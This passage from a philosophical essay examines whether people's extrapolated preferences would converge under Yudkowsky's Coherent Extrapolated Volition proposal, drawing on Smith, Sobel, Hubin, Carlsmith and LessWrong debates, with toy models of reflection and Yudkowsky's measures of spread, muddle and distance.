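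If Sobel is right, two idealised agents can want different futures for good reasons, without either being mistaken. Their disagreement would therefore not show that a system had extrapolated one of them badly.

### Whether agreement is likely

Sobel's second objection concerns the historical evidence. He accepts that moral argument has sometimes produced agreement, but much of that argument contained errors of fact or logic. Much of it also addressed people who could not object, or who already shared the speaker's upbringing and moral vocabulary. It often succeeded because the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to its quality. Agreement reached in these ways is not evidence about what fully rational people would think. The religious influence that Smith and Parfit regretted weakens Smith's case further, because a great deal of past moral agreement rested on religious authority.

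Sobel also doubts that the shared evaluative language helps Smith's case. People who use the same moral words already agree about a lot, and arguing may simply make them notice this. To support his claim, Smith would need cases in which facts and good reasoning led people from radically different cultures to agree. Sobel says Smith has not provided any.

Hubin thinks that correcting people's beliefs during deliberation can change what they want more than many philosophers allow. Two people who disagree about welfare policy may agree once they learn what each policy does. Learning facts can even change what a person wants for its own sake. Someone who loves dangerous sports may love them less after learning how much they frighten his family, but only because he also cares about his family.

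The third condition of full rationality, correct deliberation, must therefore produce most of the agreement, and Hubin gives three reasons to doubt that it can. One is that some people's starting desires are too far apart. Suppose one person wants others to flourish for its own sake, and another wants them to suffer and die for its own sake. Even if both learn all the facts and make their desires as coherent as possible, Hubin sees no reason to expect them to move closer together.

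Deliberation might also make people disagree more. Hubin imagines two people who begin with a small disagreement about how steeply income tax rates should rise with income. As they learn more and make their views more systematic, one comes to want a radically equal society and the other a society with free markets or rewards for merit. They now disagree about tax far more than before.

Finally, there may be more than one way to make the same desires coherent. Hubin describes someone who likes strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines, and asks what mistake this person is making. If the person wanted tidier tastes, he could come to like all berries and no citrus fruit, or he could come to like all five fruits. Hubin calls a set of desires D′ an *admissible successor* of D if someone who starts with D can reach D′ by losing false beliefs, gaining relevant true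 ones and deliberating correctly, with no rational error on the way. He thinks it almost certain that some sets have at least two admissible successors. If so, even two people who began with identical desires could end with different ones. This path dependence also applies to a single person's desires.

The tax example is invented. Hubin argues that Smith's account of deliberation does nothing to rule out people diverging, but he does not claim to have proved that they would.

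Even the effect of correcting beliefs depends on giving everyone full information. In *The Moral Problem: A Correction to the Key Thought*, Jackson (2024) thinks Smith should drop this requirement. He describes a doctor who has three drugs for a serious but not life-threatening disease. Drug B will probably cure the patient partly. One of drugs A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor can't find out which. In fact A is the cure, so her fully informed self would want her to give A. Jackson thinks she ought to give B, because either of the other drugs could kill the patient, as far as she knows. But without the requirement of full information, people with different evidence might go on wanting different policies, and the least controversial source of agreement would be weaker.

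### Smith's narrower claim

In 2024 Smith called his attempt to show that rational agents would converge "a failure". He illustrates the problem with two invented philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, while Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, who judges them by principles that people could justify to one another. Both are excellent reasoners, and each has examined the other's premises and rejected them on grounds he finds satisfactory.

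To show that people who disagree would converge if they were ideal, Smith needs to say which of them has made a mistake. He cannot say it is whoever started from false premises about what is desirable, because he defined what is desirable as what ideal reasoners agree on, and so cannot use it to pick out the ideal reasoners. In 1994 he tried to exclude people who were guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now accepts that he could not identify these faults without assuming in advance what ideal reasoners would want. He credits Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath with raising the problem in 2010.

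He has also given up the claim that all reasons must be shared. He now thinks people may base their lives on whatever desires they happen to have, and even ideal agents may live very differently from one another. This amounts to accepting Sobel's point about ice cream.

Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of success. A parasite lives off a host, so a good parasite does this well. An agent uses its beliefs to satisfy its desires, and it can do this well or badly. The best agents do what they have reason to do, and do so *robustly*, meaning that they would still do it if circumstances changed.

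Even an agent who is fully informed, consistent and self-controlled may be unable to get what he wants, because of his own earlier choices or because of other people. At twenty he may want only excitement and wreck the health he will need at sixty. Other people may get in his way unless they happen to want compatible things, he is strong enough to dominate them, or he lives out of their reach. He would be safer if everyone, including himself at every age, also had two desires. One is a desire to help, which for Smith means wanting all agents to have the ability to learn how to get what they want and to get it. The other is a desire not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability, as long as they do not interfere with others. Smith concludes that an ideal agent has both desires and lives among others who have them.

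All possible ideal agents would then converge on the desires to help and not to interfere. Smith admits that the content and relative weight of these desires are extremely vague. He suggests that people could make them more definite by agreeing on social rules, or by doing more moral philosophy that starts from the two desires. He defers the argument that no better account of an ideal agent exists.

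Hubin had warned that securing convergence by writing particular desires into the definition of rationality would be "too easy to be worth doing". Smith instead derives these desires from robustness. But his argument shows most clearly that an agent gains when *other people* want to help him and not to interfere. It is less clear why the agent must want to help them and not interfere in return, especially if he is powerful enough to do without their goodwill.

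The new argument is also less useful to someone who wants to extrapolate real people. Hubin's lover of suffering would not acquire a desire to help by learning more facts or making his desires more coherent. Smith would say that this man is not yet ideal. The designers of a simulation would have to build the desire to help into their idealisation, which would mean choosing a value for him. Even then, people who wanted both to help and not to interfere could disagree about a lot. With these desires, Ana and Ben, two of the idealised agents who rated futures earlier, would presumably both reject extinction, but Ana could still prefer an Earth that stays much as it is, while Ben preferred a single civilisation remade by technology.

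### What people share as humans

A more modest argument, common in discussions of AI, concerns only human beings. People have much the same brains. A complex organ such as the eye depends on many genes working together, and because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, such an organ can persist only if nearly everyone carries most of the genes for it. The same should apply to the complex machinery behind anger, love of one's children or a sense of fairness. If people's deepest motives come from this common machinery, and many of their disagreements come from false beliefs or different upbringings, then extrapolation should remove much of what divides them and leave what they share. Ku similarly expects that people's underlying norms largely overlap, but that those of all possible agents do not.

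Hubin's paper gives this argument some support, although he is pessimistic about convergence among humans too. He allows that there may be nobody who wants others to suffer for its own sake, or that anyone who does may have other desires that an argument could appeal to. He also mentions, following Gibbard, that humans may be naturally inclined to reach agreement with one another about norms. Either possibility could lead humans to converge. This wouldn't help Smith, who needs the agreement to come from reason and not from a lucky feature of human nature, but it would be enough for CEV, because its designers need to know only whether humans would agree.

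But shared machinery can produce different results. Almost every child has the ability to learn a language, but children in Japan and Peru learn different ones. Moral upbringing might work in the same way, and if so, there may be no common set of values for extrapolation to find. Identical motives can also set people against each other. In Howard's example, two parents both reach for the same life preserver because they love their children equally. And if people agree because they are inclined to adjust to one another, the result may depend on whether the system extrapolates them together or separately. How deep the differences between people go is partly an empirical question, and studies of moral disagreement provide some evidence on it.

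### Agreement on abstract aims

Another argument from the AI discussion is that people who want different things disagree less when their aims are described more generally. For example, one person might love seafood and hate pizza, while another has the opposite tastes. If each dislikes the mere existence of the other's favourite food, no world is perfect for both. But both want tasty food, and both could be happy enough in a world where everyone eats what they like. The hypothesis is that most people's values converge in this way as they are described more abstractly, until they all amount to something like human flourishing.

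A counting argument supports it. An abstract description leaves out detail, so there are fewer abstract states of the world than concrete ones, and many different concrete goals become the same abstract goal. For example, Ana, Ben and Chen rated four futures: P (Earth preserved), Q (many communities), R (one remade civilisation) and S (extinction). Ignoring ties, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank them. Grouping P, Q and R as "humanity survives" leaves two categories and only two possible rankings. Ana, Ben and Chen rank the four futures differently, but all prefer survival to extinction.

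This agreement is useful because all three would accept an AI choosing at random among P, Q and R if the alternative were extinction. The random choice has an expected rating of about 63 for Ana and Chen and about 58 for Ben, while they would each rate extinction 0.

But the counting argument applies to any grouping, even one unrelated to what people care about. Two people ranking the four futures at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of producing the same ranking, and a 1 in 2 chance of agreeing about any given pair. Some agreement therefore appears only because there is less to disagree about, and it settles fewer questions. Agreement also isn't guaranteed, since Hubin's lover of suffering would oppose human flourishing however abstractly it was described.

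Suppose Ana and Ben agree to aim for flourishing, and the AI has to choose between P and R. Ana thinks people flourish when they live much as they do now, on an Earth they recognise. Ben thinks they flourish when technology has freed them from old limits. Ana still strongly prefers P and Ben still strongly prefers R, so their agreement does not settle the choice.

The AI could try to define flourishing precisely, for example as years of healthy life. That might settle the choice in favour of R, but Ana could reply that she never meant only healthy years. A defender of the abstraction argument can answer that good abstractions are features of the world and don't depend on anyone's values. Two stars orbiting each other form a simple system regardless of what astronomers care about, and flourishing might likewise be a real pattern that Ana and Ben have both noticed. Even so, they would have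 to care more about that pattern than about the details in which P and R differ, and their ratings suggest that they don't.

Sobel had anticipated the difficulty in his reply to Smith. Two people may both want to hear the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* played very loud, or they may only both want to hear music. He thought all rational agents might well agree on something as general as wanting to live a good life, but he didn't find such agreement very interesting. He also worried that a defender of convergence could answer every apparent disagreement by describing the desires in more general terms. The level of detail in the candidate futures will therefore affect how much agreement a simulation finds.

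The food example works as well as it does because people can eat different dinners. Q applies the same solution to whole ways of life by having many self-governing communities, and Ana and Ben both rate it fairly highly. An abstract aim can suggest such a compromise, but they accept it because of Q's details.

The arguments for convergence would establish different things if they succeeded. Smith's 1994 argument would show that all possible rational agents converge on everything except matters of taste. His 2024 argument would also apply to all possible ideal agents, but only to their desires to help and not to interfere. The argument from shared architecture would show that humans converge on whatever their common nature determines. The argument from abstraction would show that most humans converge, but only on abstract aims.

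## The view that preferences need not settle, even within one person

The arguments for convergence mostly assume that each person's extrapolated preferences settle. Hubin's example of a fruit eater who could tidy up his tastes in two equally rational ways suggests that they may not. Some critics of CEV go further and argue that small accidents could determine anyone's extrapolated preferences, even on much more important questions.

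### The order of the arguments

Yudkowsky gave these critics a clear target in *The Meaning of Right* (2008), part of a series of essays about what moral words mean. He describes what a person means by "right" as a computation in her head that is much too large to write out. It covers things she already cares about, such as happiness, survival and justice, and any arguments that would move her if she heard them. In his view, when two people argue about what is right, both are trying to estimate what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think.

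While the series was coming out, a commenter called Marcello objected that there may be no single thing a person would believe after all that thinking. The order in which she hears the arguments and her mood when she hears them could affect which ones she comes to trust. These influences may be slight at first, but each argument she accepts changes how she judges the next. LessWrong readers still call this Marcello's objection.

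Suppose Ann hears two arguments about tradition. One is that old customs contain the results of long trial and error, so people should not drop a custom just because they can't explain it. The other is that people have always defended cruel customs in this way, so a custom that nobody can explain deserves suspicion. If Ann hears the defence of custom first and accepts it, the attack may look like the kind of cleverness she has just learned to distrust. If she hears the attack first, the defence may look like an excuse. She hears the same arguments either way, and she need not reason badly at any point.

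Yudkowsky's definition excludes some influences. He says that if somebody slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing people would still not be right. Ann could treat a bad mood similarly and ignore any beliefs it had caused. The order of the arguments is harder to exclude, because she has to hear them in some order and neither order resembles the pill.

Marcello's objection would be serious even if the order of arguments decided only how much people valued tradition, equality or the natural world. Some people read it as saying that a clever enough order could persuade anyone of almost anything, which goes well beyond what the example supports. One of CEV's defenders on LessWrong thought that no order of arguments would convince well-informed and intelligent people that destroying all life on Earth was a good thing. He had no proof of this, but the objection doesn't depend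 on such extreme cases.

### Different lives

Wei Dai, another regular contributor to LessWrong, extended the worry from arguments to life experiences. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had discussed in a post the idea that an AI could learn a person's values by placing her in many simulated environments, with false memories of how she got there, and watching what she did. Dai replied that someone with different life experiences would be a different person with different values, so the observations would not add up to one consistent utility function. Shah agreed that anyone who accepts this premise should give up on finding a person's true utility function.

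Extrapolation can't avoid the problem by leaving out experience, because the years of education Fred would need before he could answer the question about AI are themselves experience. Suppose his teachers introduce him to abstract mathematics and he comes to love it. It would be odd to say he had wanted to solve equations all along. With different teachers, he might have come to love music or law.

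One answer is that Fred always wanted interesting puzzles and the respect of his neighbours, and mathematics happened to supply both. Another is that preferences can depend on circumstances without being chaotic. Someone may want a quiet life if she has children and an adventurous one if she doesn't, and both wishes may follow from one stable view of what makes a life good. Under either answer, an AI still wouldn't know which Fred to consult. If the mathematician and the musician want different futures for humanity, their shared enjoyment of puzzles doesn't determine which future the AI should bring about.

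### Three ways reflection could go

A small model illustrates how differently a person's reflection could turn out, though nobody has shown that real people follow any of its rules. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight Ann gives to tradition when she judges the future. Each round of reflection replaces *w* with a new weight *w*′.

Under a *settling rule*,

w′ = 0.5w + 0.3.

If Ann starts at 0.6, she stays there, since 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.6. From any other starting point, each round halves her distance from 0.6.

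Under a *splitting rule*,

w′ = w + 0.5w(1 − w)(2w − 1).

The last bracket is negative when *w* is below 0.5 and positive when *w* is above 0.5, so reflection pushes Ann further in the direction she already leans. She ends up at 0 or 1 unless she starts at exactly 0.5.

Under an *alternating rule*,

w′ = 1 − w.

Each round persuades Ann that she had the balance the wrong way round.

| Rule | Start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 21 rounds |
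|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Settling | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Splitting | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Splitting | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Alternating | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If Ann follows the settling rule, an AI can find her final weight fairly easily, because it hardly matters where she starts or exactly when the AI stops. Reflection of this kind removes the effects of accidents. If a good mood adds 0.02 to her starting weight, the difference shrinks to about 0.00002 after ten rounds.

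The splitting rule is much more dangerous for an AI that doesn't expect it. Here the same good mood can move Ann from 0.49 to 0.51, and she then ends up caring about almost nothing but tradition instead of ignoring it. Either result looks settled, so an AI that ran the simulation once would report a firm preference and see no sign that Ann had nearly reached the opposite one. It would have to run the simulation again from slightly different starting points to find out. But if Ann starts at 0.9, no small change of mood will stop her from reaching 1. A person may therefore be very sensitive to accidents on some questions and hardly at all on others, which makes this part of Marcello's objection the easiest to overlook.

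Under the alternating rule, Ann's view never settles, so an AI's report depends on when it stops. It reports 0.4 after 1,000 rounds and 0.6 after 1,001. The AI could detect this dependence by running one more round. It could also report the average, 0.5, but Ann never holds that view.

Real preferences involve many weights that affect one another, and arguments do not arrive in identical rounds. The same person might settle on one question, split on another and go back and forth on a third.

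### The effect of company

Because Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate people together, each person's result may also depend on who else takes part. A commenter in *CEV-tropes*, a LessWrong discussion that collects guesses about what CEV would produce, claims that the extrapolated volition of two groups combined has no predictable relation to the volitions of the two groups extrapolated separately. His reason is that belonging to a larger group means living in a different environment, and people in a different environment come to value different things.

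The splitting rule also illustrates this claim. Suppose Ann starts at 0.45 and Ben at 0.65. If each reflects alone, Ann ends at 0 and Ben at 1. Suppose instead that they first talk until both hold the average of their weights, and then reflect. The average is 0.55, so both end at 1. But if Ben had started at 0.51, the average would have been 0.48, and both would have ended at 0. Reflecting alone, Ben would have reached 1 from either starting point. So knowing only where Ann and Ben end up separately is not enough to work out where they end up together.

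The commenter's claim of "no predictable relation" is too strong even for this example, because anyone who knew the rule and both starting points could predict the result exactly. But the example does show that an AI couldn't extrapolate people one at a time and add their influence on each other afterwards. The designers would also have to choose whom to simulate Ann with. Her family, her profession and the whole of humanity may produce three different versions of her, each of whom could be equally sure of her views.

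Enlarging the group to include everyone would remove some of this discretion, but not all. Another participant in *CEV-tropes* points out that humanity may wish to create new beings with minds of their own. Either those beings count, and the group's own decisions change who belongs to it, or the people who existed first get special treatment. He adds that somebody could build a creature with bizarre preferences just to stop the group from converging.

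### Whether one adviser could know enough

Philosophers had found a related difficulty in Ideal Advisor accounts long before the LessWrong discussions. On these accounts, the best life for Ann is the one a fully informed version of her would say is best for her. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel asked how this advisor would learn what each possible life is like.

Someone comparing the lives she could lead might read descriptions of them. But a description may leave out what matters most about a life, as people often say about having children. She could instead live each life in turn, but each would affect how she experienced the later ones. After forty years in a large city, she could no longer discover what it is like to live contentedly in a remote village, unaware that anything else exists.

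A third method would have her forget each life before she begins the next, and recover all the memories at the end. She would then have to combine the verdicts of many selves with very different tastes, such as a villager and a city dweller who each preferred her own way of life. Sobel saw no reason to assume that someone who remembered being both would have one stable ranking of the two lives. He also suggested that so much experience might drive the adviser mad, or that she might find Ann's ordinary abilities so pitiful that she would think Ann better off dead.

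Rosati (1995) argued that the adviser's character is a problem as well as her memory. People take in facts from a particular point of view. A shy person and an outgoing person can go to the same party and learn different things about what parties are like. To appreciate every life fully, the adviser would need traits that no single character can combine. If she somehow acquired them all, she would be so unlike Ann that Ann would have little reason to care what she recommended. Loeb added the practical problem that the adviser's verdicts may keep changing as she learns more. But if she stops at the science of Ann's own time, what is good for Ann will depend on when Ann was born.

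These objections are less serious for CEV, which can tolerate some error, than for a theory that defines a person's good as whatever the adviser says. Nobody has to live two lives to know that a day spent reading a good book is better than a day spent being beaten up. People also compare flavours of ice cream well enough, even though they can't hold both tastes in mind at once. Where two lives are hard to compare, the adviser could leave them unranked, and it would be strange to demand more of her.

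The defence gets weaker as the options become less familiar. To guide an AI, the adviser would have to judge futures containing kinds of life no human has lived, and her guesses about these deserve the least trust. She also cannot leave many pairs of futures unranked if the system needs a utility function.

Another reply to Sobel is that the adviser needs only facts. She could learn that a life contains friendship, achievement and a certain amount of pain, and judge it from those facts without knowing what it feels like to live it. She would then not need to experience the thousand lifetimes. But someone would have to decide which facts about a life are relevant, and that decision would settle much of what the adviser was supposed to judge.

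### Choosing among procedures

Each of Sobel's ways of informing the adviser is a different procedure for idealising the same person. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what could make one such procedure the right one. A procedure might give a person more facts, more time or a far larger mind, and each can be done in many ways. Carlsmith sees no guarantee that they would all produce the same preferences. He imagines a version of himself that has grown into a superhuman mind, and wonders what authority its wishes would have over him if they struck him as alien.

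A natural option is to let the actual person choose how she is idealised. If Ann wants to know more but doesn't want anyone to alter her character, the procedure should respect that. But most people have no detailed opinions about how they should be idealised, and the opinions they do have might change with further thought. Asking Ann's idealised self to choose instead would be circular, because somebody must first decide how to idealise her. Carlsmith considers hoping that the procedures a person finds reasonable will mostly give the same result, and accepting that there is no definite answer where they don't. He also takes seriously the idea that a person may eventually have to decide what to value, because there is no answer for her to find.

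The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone would idealise at all on a view that makes value depend on people's attitudes. People make sure that a watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct, and a new battery would not make the watch more accurate. Likewise, if Ann's attitudes make things valuable for her, it isn't obvious why her informed attitudes should count for more than her current ones. A defender of idealising can answer that Ann herself wants to correct her mistakes, just as Fred would want to know which box holds the diamond. This answer is reasonable, but it guides an AI only as far as Ann's own wishes about correction do. She would clearly want to know which box holds the diamond, but she may have no wish about whether to study history before economics.

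One critic on LessWrong asked why a person's behaviour in an invented situation should reveal her true values better than her behaviour in her actual life. Suppose a man has lived by his religion for seventy years and has heard and rejected the arguments against it. An AI might find a course of study that would have led him to give it up, but it could not simply assume that this version of him was the real one.

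The other critic suspected that designers with no principled way to choose a procedure would pick the one whose results they liked. Extrapolation would then add only an appearance of neutrality to the designers' own judgement. Designers could partly guard against this by fixing the procedure before they saw any results. They would still choose it based on the results they expected, at least in easy cases. For example, they would reject any procedure that they expected to tell everyone to commit murder.

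### Learning about order effects

One reply to Marcello treats the effect of order as another fact for the person to consider. Suppose the AI tells the simulated Ann that she would have reached the opposite view of tradition if she had heard the same arguments in reverse order. Most people would be uncomfortable to learn this. The hope is that she would then keep reflecting until her view no longer depended on the order.

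This would work in some cases. If Ann notices that she is following the alternating rule, she can decide to move only halfway each time. Half of *w* plus half of 1 − *w* is 0.5, so she reaches 0.5 in one round and stays there. If she realises that a good mood made an argument seem better than it was, she can reconsider it another day.

The splitting rule is harder to escape. If Ann learns that one version of her ends at 0 and another at 1, she still doesn't know which is right. She could compromise on 0.5, although neither version thinks it is correct. She could let her present leaning decide, but then the original accident would again affect the result. Or she might not be troubled by the split. Many people know they would have had another religion if they had grown up elsewhere, and they keep their own without feeling they have made a mistake.

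It may also matter when Ann learns about order effects. If she learns early, she may become suspicious of all arguments, while later on she may already have good-sounding reasons for thinking that her own order was the better one. The person who proposed this reply on LessWrong called it a hypothesis, which seems right. Experiments show that the order of questions can change people's moral judgements, but this doesn't tell us whether people who learn about the effect go on to reach the same answer.

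### Stopping early

Extrapolation might also be fairly stable over a short distance and break down only when taken too far. One LessWrong contributor suggested extrapolating only modestly, to a version of the person with perhaps twice the intelligence, ten times as long to think and ten times as much information. He compared the process to finding the lowest point in a valley. From far away the valley seems to have one smooth floor, but up close it has many hollows, and a more exact search could end in any of them. On this view, extrapolation gives a useful direction, but the AI should stop before the small hollows affect the result.

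In the table, the two versions of Ann are at 0.41 and 0.59 after ten rounds of the splitting rule. They lean in opposite directions, but both still care about tradition and about other things, and a future that suited one would probably be tolerable to the other. Ten rounds later they are at 0.04 and 0.96. An AI that stopped at ten rounds would avoid these extremes, but it would not have found Ann's settled preference, because she doesn't have one. The two versions could still favour different futures at that point. Stopping early doesn't help under the alternating rule, where Ann's preferences differ as much between rounds ten and eleven as between any later consecutive rounds.

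The designers also have to decide when to stop extrapolating. The point at which extrapolation becomes unstable may vary by question and by person, so using the same number of rounds for everyone could cut some people off too soon. Fred needs only a few seconds for the boxes but years for the question about AI. If the extrapolation stops while he is still confused, the result will be stable only because he hasn't reached the hard part.

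How much a short reflection can achieve also depends on what people are looking for. If they are working out what they themselves care about, a hundred years of thought may take them most of the way to where they would be after a billion. If there is a moral truth that does not depend on them, a hundred years may leave them far from it. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion illustrated this with invented guesses at the probability that a century of reflection would avoid huge moral errors, 90 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. This difference explains why people who disagree about the nature of morality also disagree about when to stop reflecting.

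### Accepting several end points

Perhaps an AI doesn't need to find a single end point. A person may have many possible end points, all far better than the present, and picking one at random would then do little harm. One defender of CEV imagined a thousand copies of a thoughtful person living together in comfort and discussing what an AI should do until a large majority supported some plan. He agreed that slightly different versions of this arrangement might choose very different plans, but he would still be glad to have a random one of those plans decide the future. He thought that each would be much better than turning everything into paperclips.

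A critic replied that extrapolation might leave nothing coherent. Defenders found this hard to believe, because people already have preferences and act on them. They argued that someone who claims to have no coherent preferences will still refuse to hand over the money in his bank account, and that extrapolation should return something at least as coherent as he is now. The critic answered that he did want to keep his money, but that this was a fact about his present self and did not show what would survive long reflection. It is very unlikely that all of a person's concerns would vanish, but those that survive may not be the ones that would decide between candidate futures.

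The harder problem is deciding what makes an end point acceptable. People living in a future may not complain about it even if nobody would have chosen it beforehand. If the standard is instead what the present person would choose, the most important question still depends on her unextrapolated preferences. The two versions of Ann can't settle the question either, since the one at 0.96 may regard a world without tradition as a catastrophe. A random choice is only as good as the worst end point that has a serious chance of being picked.

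Yudkowsky called this kind of unpredictability *spread*, and he wanted an AI to be less willing to act on a wish that had a lot of it. The versions of Ann at the two end points disagree about tradition, but they may still have a great deal in common. Both could want children to be healthy, and neither need want humanity to die out. An AI that ran her reflection many times, varying the order of the arguments and the company she kept, could look for wishes that appeared in every run. It could never try every order, so a wish that appeared in a thousand runs might still be missing from the next.

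## The view that partial agreement is enough, and what should count as agreement

In an explanation quoted on LessWrong's reference page on CEV, Yudkowsky says that "coherent" is an instruction for the AI to "only act on the coherent parts" of people's wishes, not a prediction that those wishes will turn out coherent. He never claimed that extrapolation would give one answer to every question. Where someone's reflection could reach several different conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable routes open and not decide the matter itself.

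On this view, a failure to converge on some question limits what the AI does but doesn't defeat the proposal. If Ann wants children to be healthy on every path but values tradition only on some, the AI could protect children's health and do nothing about tradition. But the AI would need a *convergence criterion*, a rule for when preferences are close enough to count as agreeing.

### Spread, muddle and distance

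In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested three quantities for judging how far an AI could rely on an extrapolated wish. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

*Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is. If the AI can predict that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, or that he won't, his wish has no spread. If it can predict only a 30 per cent chance that he will want one, the wish has spread. The unpredictability may come from quantum randomness, information the AI lacks, or a calculation that would take too long.

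*Muddle* is self-contradiction. Suppose that Fred will not want a banana if he gets one, but will complain indignantly if he doesn't get one. The AI can predict both reactions perfectly and still have no way to please him. Fred is also muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be outraged to find box A empty.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present person and how uncertain the steps leading to it are. Fred's actual decision is at distance zero. At a short distance, he would readily agree with the wish once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous.

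A wish can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If every possible version of Fred ended up with the same incomprehensible wish, that wish would have no spread but great distance. In Yudkowsky's example, someone can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but would predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person. Extrapolating his wish to be nicer removes the spread. Extrapolating a person's wishes about who to become could also add spread, because someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may be unsure about millions of later decisions.

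A population can be predictable even when its members are not. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of extrapolated people would agree with a proposition, although it might not know how any one of them would answer. If a million people each had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the share who agreed would almost certainly be within 0.2 percentage points of 80. But the chances may not be independent, especially if the system extrapolates people together. An accident early in their discussions could lead nearly everyone to agree in one run and nearly everyone to disagree in the next. Yudkowsky accepts that enough spread in the results would make it impossible to say what humanity wanted, and that CEV would then fail as a solution.

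### Coherence and influence

Yudkowsky defines *coherence* as strong agreement among many people whose wishes on the matter have little spread or muddle, provided that no strong disagreement counters it. Coherence increases as more people agree, feel strongly and hold settled views. It decreases as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent.

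He gives no formula. One simple possibility is to multiply the size of each group by the strength and the clarity of its preference, each on a scale from 0 to 1. To use invented numbers, the larger group might score

60 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6,

and the smaller group

10 × 1 × 0.9 = 9.

If the larger group became perfectly clear about what it wanted, it would score 12 and win, even though its feelings were no stronger. But Yudkowsky also thought it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. If opposition counted double, the smaller group would score 18 and could still block the larger one.

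Any such formula has to compare how strongly different people feel. Here it assumes that people in the smaller group care five times as much. Their utility functions can't show this, because each person's scale is arbitrary. A complete readout of everyone's brain might help, but somebody would still have to decide which features of a brain count as strength of feeling.

*Influence* is what the AI does to serve coherent wishes. Yudkowsky thought that ruling out a narrow range of futures should require less agreement than steering humanity into one. If there were 1,000 possible futures, forbidding one would leave people 999, while choosing one would take away the other 999. He also thought that distance and spread should weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand.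 Yudkowsky would not encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but he would stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

This caution makes sense if the AI may have extrapolated people wrongly, but inaction has its own effects. If extrapolated people disagree about whether to protect an unpopular minority, an AI that does nothing leaves the minority to whoever has power over it. It can also be hard to say whether an action prevents something or brings something about. Ending ageing would prevent deaths and also create a world unlike any that people have lived in. Counting the futures that an action removes avoids arguments over wording, but it requires a sensible way to count futures.

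Yudkowsky expected love to produce more coherence than hatred. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hated each other, so their wishes cancelled out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes added up, "coherent like the photons in a laser". But wishes born of hatred cancel out only when the hatred is mutual, and if nine groups all hate a tenth, their wishes add up too.

### Why Yudkowsky demoted these rules

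Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky withdrew the rules about coherence and influence as fixed parts of the proposal. He had written them two days earlier and now thought he had confused two purposes. CEV was meant to be an *initial dynamic*, the procedure an AI starts with to ask humanity what to do next, but he had also been describing a pleasant world for people to live in afterwards, which he called a "Nice Place to Live". He moved the rules to the Nice Place to Live, and allowed them into the initial dynamic only if they didn't make it too hard to change.

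Yudkowsky was worried about inertia. Suppose the programmers make a mistake in the initial dynamic, and 85 per cent of extrapolated people want to replace the faulty part while 15 per cent strongly object. Under the original rules, the objectors might be able to keep the mistake or force a compromise that preserved half of it. A requirement to compromise would also be almost impossible to remove, because people would have to compromise about removing it. Yudkowsky was willing to live with compromise over ordinary rules, but not over the rules for changing them. He thought that a side that won strongly enough should be able to rewrite the whole procedure. He also did not want to build in guesses about a world that humanity might decide not to live in.

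The change has a drawback, because these rules would also have let a minority block something terrible. Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky supposes that only 20 per cent of people turn out to care about fairness and the rest are selfish. The selfish majority might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them. It might also rewrite the procedure so that nobody else counted. He calls this "a real possibility", but refuses to add a bill of rights to prevent it because he expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

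He kept an off switch instead. Before the AI starts to act irrevocably, the programmers, or someone they appoint as a "Last Judge", could stop it but not adjust its goals. This might prevent a disaster that the judge recognised. But replacing its own initial dynamic could be the most important thing the AI ever does, and the switch doesn't settle how much agreement the AI needs before doing so.

### What happens if nothing coheres

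When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the question pending instead of guessing, and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or carries out a controlled shutdown. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt to act on them "must fail visibly and safely". He accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense. Designers who replaced the question with one that always had an answer would be avoiding the problem.

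He does allow a small search, in which the AI could vary how far it extrapolates people, try one alternative order for the steps, and then give up. He also suggests allowing programmers who reject the outcome at least three tries. A choice among three outcomes would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. He would be extremely reluctant to let them look through sixteen, which would give them 4 bits.

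Arbital's later answer distinguishes partial from total failure to agree. Disagreement about pizza toppings is a partial failure, which the AI should ignore. If the calculation yields no agreement even about not being turned into paperclips, the designers have probably chosen "a silly way to construe" people's wishes and should reconsider it.

On its own, this answer would mean that no result could count against CEV. Agreement would support the proposal, and the designers would blame a lack of agreement on their definition of extrapolation.

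Rejecting a definition because of its results can still be reasonable. If a thermometer reads 60 degrees in a glass of ice water, people conclude that it is broken because they already know that ice water is cold. Similarly, people have good evidence that they don't want to become paperclips, so they can reject a definition which implies that they do. But nobody knows whether extrapolated people would agree about remaking humanity with technology, so a definition that yields no agreement about this might be correct.

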